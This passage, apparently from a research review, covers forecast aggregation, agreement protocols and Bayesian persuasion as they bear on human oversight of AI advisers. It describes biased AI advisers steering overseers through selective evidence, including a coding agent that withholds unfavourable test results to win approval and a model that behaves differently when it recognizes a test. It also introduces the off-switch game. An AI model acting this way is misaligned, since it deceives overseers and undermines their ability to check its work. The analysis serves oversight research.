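The obvious rule is to average the two reports. Suppose the prior is 50%, one expert has learned nothing and the other has learned the outcome. The reports are 50% and either 0% or 100%, so the average is 25% or 75%. Either way, it is 0.25 away from the right answer, and the regret is 0.25², or 0.0625. This is the worst averaging can do with nested experts, and it happens because averaging gives half the weight to the expert who has learned nothing.

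Trusting whichever forecast is further from 50% would solve that example perfectly, but it fails when the better-informed expert has learned a reason for doubt. Suppose the less-informed expert says 20% half of the time and 80% the other half. When they say 20%, the better-informed expert says 0% five times in seven and 70% two times in seven. When they say 80%, the better-informed expert says 100% and 30% at those same respective rates. Two times in seven, the aggregator receives a pair such as 20% and 70%, follows the 20% because it is more extreme, and misses the right answer by 0.5. The regret is at least 2/7 × 0.25, or 0.0714, which is worse than averaging.

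The same thing could easily happen in a code review. Suppose one reviewer has seen only that the tests pass and puts the risk of a fault at 20%. Another has seen the same test results but has also found a suspicious function, and puts the risk at 70%. The first reviewer is more confident than the second but knows less.

The best rule lies between the two. It weights each forecast x by its precision,

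φ(x) = 1 / (x(1 − x)),

which is 4 for a forecast of 50%, 6.25 for 80% and about 101 for 99%. If the forecasts are more than 0.4 apart, the rule uses the square roots of these weights, so that the more extreme forecast counts for less. It follows a forecast of 0% or 100% completely, since an honest expert gives one only when certain. Reports of 50% and 80% combine to 68%, and reports of 20% and 70% combine to 43%.

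Arieli and colleagues prove that no rule can have lower regret than this one's, which is (5√5 − 11)/8, or about 0.0225. In their proof, the less-informed expert reports either 19% or 81%, and the better-informed expert is either certain or reports the other figure. About 24% of the time, the aggregator hears one report of 19% and one of 81% and can't tell which came from the better-informed expert. Its best response is 50%, which is 0.31 away from the better-informed expert's report, so its regret is about 0.24 × 0.31², or roughly 0.0225. All of this regret comes from not knowing which expert is better informed, since an aggregator who knew could copy that expert and have no regret.

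### Independent experts and large crowds

Two experts are conditionally independent if, once the outcome is fixed, knowing one expert's signal doesn't help predict the other's. The doctors with separate tests are an example. Their knowledge overlaps, and it can be combined exactly by multiplying the odds implied by their two forecasts and dividing by the prior odds.

The aggregator doesn't know the prior, which can greatly change the correct combined forecast. Suppose both experts say 50%. If the prior was 10%, each expert has found evidence strong enough to raise it to 50%, and their combined evidence supports a forecast of 90%. If the prior was 90%, the same two reports support a forecast of 10%. Arieli and colleagues suggest guessing that the prior is the average of the two forecasts, which gives a regret of 0.0260. A small adjustment to the guess lowers this to 0.0250, and no rule can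 get below 0.0225.

Adding more experts makes the worst case worse. With a large enough crowd of identical, conditionally independent experts, the lowest achievable regret climbs back toward 0.25. Suppose a quarter of a huge crowd puts the chance of an event at 25% and the rest put it at 75%. This could happen when the prior is 50% and the event is going to happen, or when the prior is 70%, the signals follow a different pattern, and the event is not going to happen. Asking more experts produces the same split. Someone who knows the prior can tell the two cases apart, so the benchmark improves with every new expert while the aggregator doesn't.

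The proof gives a lower bound of 0.25 − 3√(log n / n) for n experts. This bound is positive only when n is about a thousand or more, so it shows little about a panel of ten models.

In these results, the experts' signals bear directly on the outcome, whereas Chen, Peng and Tang (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, study experts who can learn only about the conditions behind it. For instance, one weather pattern might make rain 30% likely and another 80%, and the experts can learn at most which pattern is present. The aggregator knows neither those two percentages nor how common each pattern is. This makes independent experts' reports harder to combine, because two reports of 70% may justify a higher figure but never one above 80%, and the aggregator doesn't know that limit.

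The table gives the lowest achievable regret, or a range that contains it. In the last column, the aggregator also knows how often each expert gives each forecast.

| How the two experts' knowledge is related | Signals about the outcome | Signals about unknown conditions | Unknown conditions, but known forecasting habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One contains the other | 0.0225 | 0.0225 | 0 |
| Conditionally independent | 0.0225 to 0.0226 | 0.0234 to 0.0255 | 0.0225 to 0.0228 |
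| No restriction | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The precision rule remains optimal for nested experts because it uses only the forecasts. Chen and colleagues found that the older rules they tested had a regret above 0.03 for independent experts, so they designed a new rule that sums weighted log-odds.

The zero in the last column has a practical use. When one honest expert's knowledge contains the other's, the better-informed expert's forecasts are more spread out, so an overseer could identify that expert from a log of past forecasts without learning how the events turned out. This does not work in the two-bit example, because the forecasts never vary.

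### When to go beyond the average

Many real experts have overlapping knowledge whose parts are substitutes. In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2022) look for rules for combining reports that work across this class, for any number of experts estimating a quantity such as next year's economic growth. They score a rule by comparing it with someone who saw every signal. The score is the share of that person's improvement on the prior that the rule is guaranteed to capture. In the example where one expert knows the outcome and the other knows nothing, averaging cuts the squared error from 0.25 to 0.0625, capturing 75% of the possible improvement.

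The ordinary definition of substitutes is too weak to help, because with two experts no rule can guarantee more than 50%, which the aggregator could get by trusting one of them at random. Under a stronger version of diminishing returns, called projective substitutes, averaging guarantees 70.6%, and no other rule based on the forecasts alone can guarantee more.

An aggregator who also knows the prior can guarantee 76.0% by extremizing, which means moving the average further from the prior. Suppose growth is usually 3% and two forecasters both predict 4%. If they used the same data, the best estimate is 4%. If each found a separate reason to add one point, the best estimate is 5%, even though each was right to predict 4% from their own evidence. The average is 4% in both cases, while extremizing gives a figure between 4% and 5%.

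The guarantees shrink as experts are added, because the aggregator can miss more information. With five experts, the guarantee is 33.6% for averaging, 41.2% for extremizing, and 20% for trusting one expert at random.

### Letting the experts talk

So far, each expert has spoken once. In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved a theorem about two people who share a prior and reason perfectly. If each knows the other's probability for some event, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end, the two probabilities must be equal. This holds even if they saw quite different evidence and neither knows what the other saw, because an honest expert's opinion is itself evidence.

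People don't respond to each other's estimates the way perfect reasoners with a shared prior would. In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson imagines that Bob gives useful quantum computers a 5% chance of arriving by 2050 and Alice gives them 90%. When Alice states her figure, she might expect Bob to move to 10% or 15% out of politeness. If both were perfect reasoners with a shared prior, her best guess should be that he would move to 90%, though he might end up a little above or below that depending on what else he knows.

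Aumann's theorem describes the end of a conversation that might take forever. Aaronson showed that it needn't be long. If the two take turns announcing their current estimates, they will agree to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of messages on the order of

1/(δε²).

Two people need on the order of 1,000 messages to bring their estimates within 10 percentage points of each other nine times out of ten. Each message can be as short as two bits, which is enough to encode "high", "medium" or "low". The number of messages doesn't depend on how much either person knows.

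While the two are still likely to be more than ε apart, each announcement tends to surprise the listener and reduce the expected squared error by roughly δε². That error starts at no more than 0.25 and can't go below zero, so disagreements that large can't continue indefinitely.

Agreeing can be far easier than finding the answer. If Alice and Bob each hold a long string of bits and the answer is a randomly chosen function of both strings, they would have to exchange a number of bits proportional to the strings' length to estimate it even roughly. Aaronson explicitly sets aside whether their agreed figure is accurate.

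With nested knowledge, it is. Suppose the AI system's knowledge contains the overseer's, and the system announces its probability p = Pr(Y | T). By the nesting equation, the overseer's signal S would not change that forecast, so

Pr(Y | S, p) = E[Pr(Y | S, T) | S, p] = E[Pr(Y | T) | S, p] = p.

The overseer should adopt p whatever S is, and p is also the forecast of someone who sees both signals. One announcement from the system is therefore enough for both to agree on the correct forecast. If the overseer speaks first, the conversation takes one more message, because nothing the overseer says can change the system's forecast. But the overseer has to know that the system's knowledge includes the overseer's own. An overseer who thinks the reverse might be true could reasonably give the system's forecast less weight.

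### When agreement means accuracy

Complements are the opposite extreme, and they also occur outside the two-bit example. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of games in which the parties recommend actions instead of stating probabilities. In a simple case, each party holds a random digit from 0 to 9, and they share a prize if they correctly name the last digit of the sum. The prize is slightly larger when the answer is 0.

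Each party considers all ten answers equally likely, so the small bonus leads both to recommend 0. They learn nothing by repeating their recommendations. They still agree completely and are right one time in ten, although either could make the other certain by reading out a single digit.

The strong substitutes condition of Frongillo and colleagues, under which agreement implies accuracy, rules out such cases. It requires the two signals to be substitutes at the start and at every later point in any possible conversation. Whatever the parties have revealed so far, learning Alice's exact signal must help someone who has Bob's signal no more than it helps someone who has only followed the conversation. Frongillo and colleagues call this condition rectangle substitutes, because a conversation always narrows the table of possible signal pairs to a rectangle. Nested signals always satisfy it.

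The condition works because, if Alice and Bob agree closely, Bob would learn little from being told which narrow band, such as 60% to 62%, her forecast is in. He can nearly always tell already, because his own forecast is usually in the same band.

Once the band is known, Alice's exact signal would add very little for someone who has only followed the conversation, because every signal in the band leads to nearly the same forecast. By the substitutes condition, it would add no more for Bob, so his forecast must already be close to the one they would reach by pooling all their information.

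If the average squared gap between their forecasts is at most 4ε, each forecast's average squared distance from the pooled one is at most 10ε^(1/3). This guarantee is weak in practice, because the two forecasts have to match to within about 0.006 of a percentage point for it to limit the typical distance from the pooled forecast to 10 percentage points. Agreement may well be better evidence than the bound suggests, but the theorem doesn't establish that. If the condition holds only approximately, the guarantee weakens by the size of the shortfall.

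The condition also makes agreement last. Without it, two parties can agree, keep talking and then disagree sharply. Bedaywi and colleagues give an example in which the parties should keep talking for a very long time. Each party holds a whole number from 1 to 1,000, and the two numbers are either equal or one apart. The parties have to decide which, and the odds make "different" seem slightly more likely to anyone whose number isn't at an end of the range.

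Usually both say "different" at once. This reveals only that neither holds 1 or 1,000. If they say it again, neither holds 2 or 999. Someone holding 500 could need hundreds of rounds to learn anything decisive, and until then would be agreeing with a recommendation that is wrong more than a third of the time. They could have settled the question with two bits, by each saying whether their number was odd or even.

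This suggests designing the conversation instead of having the parties repeat their conclusions. If some exchange of c bits would lead to a good decision, Bedaywi and colleagues' algorithm efficiently finds an exchange that leads to one almost as good. It sorts each party's possible observations into a limited number of groups, chosen so that replacing each observation with its group barely affects the outcome of any short conversation.

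The resulting exchange can be exponentially longer than c bits, but its length doesn't depend on how many things each party might have observed. For perfect decisions, some exponential growth is provably unavoidable for any efficient algorithm unless P = NP. A suitably short exchange exists whenever the condition of Frongillo and colleagues holds, and in many cases where it fails, including the game with odd and even numbers. But the algorithm needs the full information structure as its input, so whoever designs the exchange must first know what each party might know.

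### Conversations with imperfect people

A perfect reasoner has a probability for every possible state of the world and updates all of them correctly after each remark. No human overseer can do this. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces the assumption of perfect reasoning with a condition that could be checked against records.

They imagine a doctor and a predictive model assessing a new case together each day. The model has learned from far more patients, but the doctor notices things that are hard to record, such as how a patient reacts to touch. The model gives a probability, the doctor responds with another, and they take turns until the two figures are close. Later, both learn what happened to the patient.

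The condition, called conversation calibration, requires the outcome to have occurred on 60% of the days when the model opened with 70% and the doctor replied with 60%. The same must hold for every other pair of figures and for every later round, and the model must meet a matching condition. The doctor has to take into account only the model's latest figure, whereas a perfect reasoner would take into account the whole conversation.

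If both are calibrated in this way over enough days, their forecasts come within ε of each other in at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds on all but a fraction δ of days. This bound has the same form as Aaronson's but doesn't assume a shared prior. On the days they reach agreement, their final forecasts are also more accurate on average than either party's first ones. The worst case is still about 1,000 rounds when ε is 10 percentage points and δ is 10%. If the two recommend treatments instead of stating probabilities, a similar result holds with a limit of 1/(εδ), or about 100 rounds.

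Collina and colleagues provide an algorithm that makes any existing model meet its half of the condition, but nothing can make the doctor meet the other half. A doctor who defers whenever the model sounds confident, or who never changes their mind, will probably fail to meet it. Checking whether the condition is met also requires knowing the outcomes, and a reviewer who approves research plans may never find out which of them were unsound.

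Even if the two parties improve on their first forecasts, they could still agree on something far from what they jointly know. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives a stronger guarantee. Over many days, the final forecasts do about as well as the best linear formula, or weighted sum, of everything that either party observes. The parties don't need to share their observations or even understand each other's data.

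The result requires a weak learning condition, meaning that whenever a formula using both parties' information could beat a constant guess, some formula using only one party's information can also beat it, at least slightly. Linear formulas always satisfy this condition. In the two-bit example, the best linear formula is to say 50% every time, so the guarantee holds but is useless. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a conversation can make use of information that is useful only in combination, because it compares the conversation only with formulas that can't use such information either.

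The doctor must also make good use of private observations as well as be calibrated. For each pair of latest announcements, the doctor's forecasts must be at least as accurate as the best linear formula based on what the doctor can see. An experienced clinician might manage this for familiar conditions but not for rare ones.

Collina and colleagues also show that the back-and-forth is necessary. They construct a case in which linear formulas give the best possible forecasts, both for each party alone and for the two together, but no way of combining the two opening forecasts does as well as pooling the information. An overseer who collects only one report from each adviser can therefore lose information that a conversation would have brought out, even with the best rule for combining the reports.

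### Starting from different beliefs

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, still assumes perfect reasoners but not a shared prior, on the grounds that a person and an AI can't be expected to start with the same beliefs about every task. N agents, some human and some AI, aim to agree to within ε on the expected values of M objectives.

For one human, one AI and one task, the procedure takes on the order of

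D + 1/(ε²δ²)

messages, where D is the number of possible states of the task. The second term resembles the earlier bounds. The first is the cost of talking until the two have a common prior to reason from, and it can be enormous. If 50 yes-or-no facts describe a task, D is about 10¹⁵.

Nayebi also proves that, in some cases, any procedure must use at least on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits. In the proof, each agent holds a random number and all of them must agree on a scaled version of the sum, so every pair has to exchange enough bits to bring their estimates close together. This requirement becomes impractical when the number of tasks or agents is astronomically large, but for one human and one AI on one task it is only a handful of bits. This lower bound doesn't depend on D, so it leaves open whether another procedure could avoid the 10¹⁵ messages that this particular procedure might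 use.

A second version of the procedure allows for limited computing power and garbled messages. The human no longer has to calculate exactly, but must be able to score any state of the task and draw samples from the AI's initial beliefs. This version adds a further slowdown that grows exponentially with the number of states, agents and tasks.

In the main version, the human must be perfectly rational and know the AI's initial knowledge partition. The partition is a complete list of which situations the AI could tell apart before the conversation began, but it doesn't show which situation the AI is actually in. Aaronson needs the same assumption, because a listener can't interpret a message without working out what the speaker would have said in other circumstances. Such a list is easy to write for a doctor and a single blood test, but nobody has one for a model trained on much of the internet.

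## Does an overseer's private knowledge protect against a biased adviser?

If an adviser honestly reports what it believes, the overseer only has to work out how to combine the reports. But an adviser with its own aims can steer the decision without lying, by choosing which evidence the overseer sees. Economists call this Bayesian persuasion. In their models, the adviser gains even though the overseer reasons perfectly and knows exactly how the adviser selects the evidence.

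### A prosecutor who designs the investigation

In the standard example, from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), a prosecutor tries to persuade a judge to convict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants the right verdict, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He decides which witnesses to call and which tests to run, but he must report the full results, and the judge knows what he chose.

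With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone and is right 70% of the time. If the investigation always found the truth, she would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor gets more convictions with a flawed investigation. Out of 1,000 defendants, it incriminates all 300 who are guilty and 300 of the 700 who are innocent. An incriminated defendant therefore has a 50% chance of being guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that only 30% are guilty.

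She gains nothing from the investigation. She correctly convicts the 300 guilty defendants and acquits 400 innocent ones, so she is still right in 70% of cases.

No other investigation would get the prosecutor more convictions. The judge's probabilities after hearing the result must average out to the 30% she started with, as they do here:

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3.

If each conviction needs a probability of at least 50%, at most 30/50 of cases can end in one.

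When the judge thinks guilt is exactly 50% likely, both verdicts are equally good for her, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she chooses the one the prosecutor prefers. This assumption matters little, because if she acquitted instead, the prosecutor could incriminate slightly fewer innocent people and still get almost as many convictions.

### Giving the judge a private clue

In the example so far, the judge learns about a defendant only from the prosecutor. Suppose she also has a private source that is right 70% of the time, for guilty and innocent defendants alike, and whose errors are unrelated to the investigation's. The prosecutor knows how accurate the source is but not whether it indicates guilt or innocence in a given case. Kamenica and Gentzkow show how to extend their method to a judge like this.

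An incriminating clue multiplies the odds of guilt by 7/3, and an exonerating clue multiplies them by 3/7. To get a conviction whichever way the clue points, the investigation alone must raise the probability of guilt to 70%. An exonerating clue then brings the odds back to even:

(0.7 / 0.3) × (0.3 / 0.7) = 1.

The tie rule applies again, so the judge convicts. At most 30/70 of cases, or about 43%, can now end in conviction. The prosecutor has to reduce the share of innocent people he incriminates from 3 in 7 to 9 in 49, or about 18%. Out of 1,000 defendants, the judge convicts the 300 who are guilty and about 129 who are innocent. Wrongful convictions fall from 30% of all cases to about 13%, and her accuracy rises from 70% to about 87%.

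The prosecutor only slightly prefers the investigation to running none. Without one, an incriminating clue would raise the judge's probability of guilt from 30% to exactly 50%, and she would convict in the 42% of cases where she got such a clue.

Under the new investigation, the judge's clue never changes her verdict. She convicts everyone the investigation incriminates and knows that everyone else is innocent. The clue still helps her because the prosecutor has to make the incriminating evidence strong enough that she will convict even when the clue points to innocence. Without an investigation, the clue would be worthless to her, since following it would make her right 70% of the time, the same as acquitting everyone. If the prosecutor didn't know about the clue and kept his original investigation, she would act on it and be right 82% of the time.

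She also has to keep the clue to herself until he has settled on an investigation. If she shows it to him first and it is incriminating, her probability of guilt is already 50%, so he investigates nothing and she convicts. If it is exonerating, her probability is about 16%, and he can design an investigation that gets a conviction 31% of the time. Overall, convictions return to 60% and her accuracy to 70%. Sharing knowledge early helps when both parties are honest, but here it removes all of her protection.

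### When a better clue makes the judge worse off

Kolotilin (2018) shows in *Optimal information disclosure* that a more accurate clue can protect the judge less. In his example, a school chooses how to grade students, 20% of whom are good, and an employer hires anyone with at least a 50% chance of being good. The employer also interviews each student, and the interview is right with probability p.

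The school can award a strong grade that gets a student hired even after a bad interview, or a weaker grade that gets a student hired only after a good interview. But the school can give the strong grade to fewer students before it stops being credible. The school switches to the weaker grade when the interview's accuracy, p, passes 1/√2, or about 70.7%. The employer's gain then drops to zero, because a good grade and a good interview together only just justify hiring. As the interview's accuracy rises from 70.7% to 80%, the share of students who get hired rises from 28% to 32%.

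The courtroom has the same turning point, just above the 70% clue. The table applies Kolotilin's calculation to the prosecutor.

| How often the clue is right | Defendants convicted | Innocent people convicted, as a share of all defendants | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 60.0% | 30.0% | 70.0% |
| 60% | 50.0% | 20.0% | 80.0% |
| 70% | 42.9% | 12.9% | 87.1% |
| 71% | 42.6% | 20.8% | 71.0% |
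| 80% | 43.3% | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| 90% | 38.5% | 9.3% | 90.0% |

Improving the judge's clue from 70% to 71% accuracy lowers her own accuracy by 16 percentage points. It is no longer worthwhile for the prosecutor to persuade a judge whose clue points to innocence, so he mostly stops trying. In nearly 98% of cases, his investigation only lowers the probability of guilt from 30% to 29%, and she follows her clue. Beyond this turning point, she is exactly as accurate as the clue alone, so she would need a clue that is right 87% of the time to match her accuracy with the 70% clue.

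A judge with a private clue never does worse by hearing the prosecutor than by relying on the clue alone, because she can always ignore him. But an adviser may reveal less when the overseer has a better independent check. Kolotilin suggests that unreliable job interviews may benefit employers, because schools then have a reason to grade more informatively.

### Private standards and private facts

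An overseer may also have private knowledge about her own preferences. Suppose half of all judges convict when the probability of guilt is at least 50%, the other half require 70%, and the prosecutor can't tell them apart. An investigation designed to meet the 50% standard would persuade lenient judges in 60% of cases and strict judges in none, so the overall conviction rate would be 30%. One designed to meet the 70% standard would persuade both kinds of judge in 43% of cases. The prosecutor therefore chooses the 70% standard, and the lenient judges reach 87% accuracy without having any evidence of their own.

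*Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver*, by Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues, proves that an adviser in settings like this gains nothing by first asking the other person for their private information and tailoring the report to the answer, because that person can give whichever answer gets them the most useful report. The judge who showed the prosecutor her clue lost out because he saw the clue itself and didn't have to rely on what she told him.

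They also find the best policy when the adviser's uncertainty about the other party follows a bell curve or another distribution from the broad log-concave family. The adviser reveals the exact state when it is below some threshold and otherwise reveals only that it is above, so the other party learns exactly how bad the bad news is but can't tell moderately good news from very good news.

*The Interval Structure of Optimal Disclosure* (Guo and Shmaya, 2019) is about private information concerning the facts. An online platform knows a product's quality, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and a customer benefits from buying only if the quality is above 3/4. If the customer has no other information, the platform reveals only whether the quality is above 1/2. Products above 1/2 have an average quality of 3/4, so the customer buys and gains nothing on average.

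Suppose the customer may have heard something favorable, which is more likely for better products. The platform uses one message for products of middling quality, and every customer who receives it buys. It uses another message for the best and the worst of the products it hopes to sell, and only customers who have heard something favorable buy after receiving it. Those customers benefit from the message for middling products, because weaker evidence would have persuaded them to buy. As in the other model, the platform gains nothing by asking customers what they have heard.

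In all of these examples, an overseer benefits from private knowledge when the adviser finds it worthwhile to persuade someone more skeptical than she turns out to be. She loses that benefit if the adviser can do better by not trying to persuade the skeptics.

### Advisers who can lie or stay silent

The prosecutor can't misreport his results, but the adviser in Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 model of cheap talk knows the facts and can send any message without penalty. Under those rules, a prosecutor who only wants convictions would call every defendant guilty, and the judge would ignore him. Her private clue wouldn't make him any more credible, so she would rely on her clue alone and be right 70% of the time.

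Cheap talk can carry some information when the two parties' aims are closer. Suppose an adviser knows a number between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. The overseer wants to estimate it exactly, but the adviser wants her estimate to be 10 too high. If she took exact figures at face value, the adviser would add 10 to each one. The adviser can credibly convey at most whether the number is above or below 30, and the overseer then estimates 65 or 15. If the number is exactly 30, the adviser wants an estimate of 40, and both options miss that by 25, so the adviser has no reason to lie. With a bias of 25 or more, the adviser can't credibly convey anything.

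An adviser with the same bias of 10 who could commit to a reporting policy in advance would reveal every number exactly. The overseer's estimates would be right on average under any policy she understood, so vagueness would add error without raising her average estimate. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's lobbyist example, disclosure depends on how strongly the adviser's wishes respond to the facts. The lobbyist's preferred policy is a weighted average of the socially best policy and a fixed goal. The lobbyist reveals everything if the best policy has more than half the weight and nothing if it has less, however extreme the fixed goal is.

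In Paul Milgrom's 1981 model of disclosure, the adviser can't lie but can leave things out. Suppose a seller can prove a product's rating, which runs from 1 to 10. A seller with a 10 will prove it, so silence implies 9 or lower. A seller with a 9 then has a reason to prove that too, and so on down the scale until silence implies a 1. Economists call this unraveling. A prosecutor who always had proof of guilt or innocence would reveal the truth in every case, because the judge would treat his silence as a sign of innocence.

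Unraveling can fail when the overseer doesn't know whether the adviser has evidence. Suppose 70% of software patches are sound, a reviewer approves any patch with at least a 50% chance of being sound, and a coding agent's reward depends on approval. The agent runs a test that gives a clear result half the time, and it shows the reviewer only the favorable results. The patches without a reported result are then the 35% of all patches that are sound but had an unclear test, plus the 30% that are flawed. Sound patches make up 35/65, or 54%, of this group, so the reviewer approves the whole group, including every flawed patch. If the test gave a clear result 60% of the time, the share would be 48%, and the reviewer would reject patches without a reported result.

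Private knowledge about the adviser can help here even if it reveals nothing about the patch. If a reviewer can see in the logs that the test gave a clear result, she knows that the patch is flawed when the agent stays silent. She can then block half of the flawed patches.

Information from elsewhere can also weaken an adviser's reason to speak up. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, study advisers who lose something by disclosing evidence that others can verify. An adviser who expects the overseer to learn the truth from someone else has less reason to accept that loss. Under some conditions, the overseer can therefore be worse off with more advisers or better outside information.

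### When competition reveals more

Suppose the judge also hears from a defense lawyer, and each lawyer can commission investigations and add any further test to what the other reveals. If the prosecutor's investigation leaves the probability of guilt at 50%, the judge convicts. The defense can then win acquittals by adding a test that clears some of the innocent defendants. If the probability is 30%, she acquits, and the prosecutor can add a test that raises it to 50% in some cases. One side can always gain by revealing more unless the judge already knows the truth, so in equilibrium, where neither lawyer can gain by changing strategy, she decides every case correctly.

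Gentzkow and Kamenica's 2017 work on competition gives a general condition for results of this kind. If every adviser can add any information they like to what the others reveal, competing advisers reveal at least as much as they would if they colluded. This guarantee can be weak. Two prosecutors who both want convictions could run the flawed investigation together, and neither would gain by revealing more.

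Biased advisers who don't take one another into account may not help at all. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two-thirds of defendants are guilty and each lawyer chooses a strategy as if the other didn't exist. The judge convicts by default, so the prosecutor reveals nothing. The defense lawyer clears every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones. Each cleared defendant therefore has a 50% chance of being guilty, and the judge acquits when the odds are even. She is right two-thirds of the time, the same as if she convicted everyone.

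### AI advisers with different aims

In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) ask how much a person can gain from a single misaligned AI adviser. The state is a string of n bits, and the person tries to guess as many of them correctly as possible. The AI sees the string and chooses its messages to make the person guess 1 for as many bits as possible. The person knows how likely each string is but has no private information.

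Let R₀ be the number of bits the person expects to get right without help. If the AI uses a policy that is optimal for its own aim, the person can expect to get at most

(n + R₀) / 2

right, so at least half of the expected errors remain. Since guessing from the prior gets at least half of the bits right, the AI can raise the person's score by at most 50%. These figures are upper limits, and the actual gain may be zero. When the bits are independent, it always is. Yachbes and Tardos found a six-bit example with related bits in which the score rises by about 26%, the ratio being 39/31.

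Ten independent cases like the prosecutor's, with each defendant represented by a bit that is 1 for guilty, show how much the assumption about private information matters. The judge gets 7 of the 10 right with or without the prosecutor's help. The general limit for someone who starts at 7 out of 10 is 8.5. If the judge also has an independent clue about each defendant that is 70% accurate, she gets about 8.7 right with the prosecutor's help. The limit doesn't apply to a person with private information, and even a fairly weak clue can be enough for them to exceed it.

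Collina and colleagues study several AI advisers whose knowledge can overlap with the user's. Unlike debaters, these advisers care about what the user finally does. None of them needs to share the user's aims, but some weighted average of their aims must come close. If u(a, y) is the value to the user of action a in state y, and Uᵢ(a, y) is its value to adviser i, the condition is

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

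for every action and state. The weights w can't be negative and add up to 1, and c is a constant.

Suppose a doctor consults several medical models, each built by a drug company. Each model favors the best treatment but gives some extra weight to its own company's drug. If the doctor has to choose one of these drugs, averaging the models' advice cancels these biases. But if every company also gains whenever the doctor prescribes any drug, no weighted average can remove the resulting bias toward prescribing. Competition therefore doesn't protect against a fault that all the models share.

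When the condition holds, the user does almost as well in every equilibrium as she would with a perfectly aligned adviser, losing at most 2ε. This guarantee requires that an aligned adviser could have led her to the best action given everything the two of them had observed. The proof uses the fact that the user would choose the best action if any one adviser switched to behaving like the aligned one. In equilibrium no adviser wants to switch, so each likes the current outcome at least as much as the one switching would produce. The weighted average of the advisers' preferences is close to the user's own, so the current outcome must be nearly as good for her too.

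The theorem assumes that the user knows the information structure and how each adviser would respond in any conversation, and that she draws the right conclusions from what they tell her. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions are unrealistic and that equilibria are hard to compute even in simpler games.

They offer two alternatives. In one, the user honestly reports her estimates and usually, but not always, picks the action that looks best. This is guaranteed to work if her information and the advisers' are substitutes in a sense strong enough that agreement implies accuracy. But with two possible actions and values on a scale from 0 to 1, it could take 60 trillion rounds of conversation to bring her estimates within 0.1 of the right values nine times in ten.

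In the other, the overseer tries out all the advisers, picks the one that serves her best on average, and uses only that one. She then does almost as well as she would with an aligned adviser. This result needs no assumption about how their knowledge is related, but it does require that the advisers she doesn't pick still care about what she does, so that they have a reason to offer her something better.

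Collina and colleagues also tested whether a weighted average of AI preferences can come close to a person's. They gave a language model 100 versions of a movie-rating prompt and compared its ratings with average human ratings. The best weighted average had about 71% less squared error than the best single version, while an unweighted average did worse than the best single version. On questions from opinion polls, combinations of up to nine language models matched individual people better than any one model did.

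This is encouraging evidence that different biases can offset one another, but the theorem requires a close match for every action and state, while the experiments measured average error. If all the models were wrong in the same direction in a rare case, the average would barely change, but the guarantee could fail.

### When the adviser's policy is unknown

In persuasion models, the adviser commits to a policy and the overseer knows what it is. Collina and colleagues argue that AI developers make a similar commitment when they release a model with fixed weights. Fixing the weights does fix the model's policy, but it doesn't reveal that policy to users.

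The judge is assured of at least 70% accuracy only if she knows the prosecutor's reporting policy. Suppose he reports "guilty" every time, but she believes his reports are right 90% of the time. Each report raises her probability of guilt from 30% to 79%, and an exonerating clue from her own source, which is right 70% of the time, lowers it only to 62%. She therefore convicts everyone and is right 30% of the time, compared with 70% if she had no adviser. If she instead believed his reports were right 80% of the time, an exonerating clue would lower her probability to 42%, so she would acquit whenever she received one and be right 70% of the time. A private clue protects an overseer who trusts her adviser too much only if it is strong enough to outweigh that trust.

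Misreading an adviser's policy can lead to bad decisions even when the adviser has no bias. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) studies algorithms that pick out a few facts about a case for a person to read. A policy that is ideal for people who consider why the algorithm chose those facts can do arbitrarily badly for people who take them at face value. For example, an algorithm could highlight an applicant's address to signal a good credit risk and their age to signal a bad one. Someone who considered only the address or age itself, and not why it was highlighted, would miss the signal.

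An overseer can try to learn an adviser's policy from its track record. Under the prosecutor's original investigation, 50% of the people he incriminated were guilty, compared with 70% under the investigation he designed for a judge with a clue. About 100 incriminating reports with known outcomes would usually be enough to tell the two policies apart. But the overseer never learns the outcome of many decisions, and an update to the AI model can change its policy. A model that can recognize a test could also behave differently during it. Collina and colleagues expect the cheap-talk model to become more relevant as AI agents retain more between conversations.

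Training may also reverse the order in which the parties commit, because developers often decide how to score a model's answers before the model learns how to respond. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that if the judge could commit to acquitting whenever she was less than certain, the prosecutor would have to reveal everything to get any convictions. A developer could similarly reward a coding agent only for patches that come with a proof the overseer can check. The reward has to depend on evidence the overseer can verify, because rewarding claims of certainty would only train the agent to claim certainty. But the overseer would then have to reject every sound patch that the agent couldn't prove correct.

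## Who should decide when the human and the AI each know something?

Unlike the prosecutor and the judge, a human and an AI may want exactly the same outcome. The human then needs no protection from a biased adviser, but one of them still has to make the final decision.

Assistance games are the usual model of this situation. The human and the AI receive the same reward, but only the human knows her own preferences, so the AI has to learn them from what she says and does. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set out an influential version, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in 2016.

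### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) used this model to study when an AI would let a person turn it off. The AI has one action in mind. It can carry out the action at once, propose it and wait for the human's answer, or switch itself off. The human knows U, the action's value to her, while the AI has only a probability for each possible value of U. Switching off is worth 0 to both of them.

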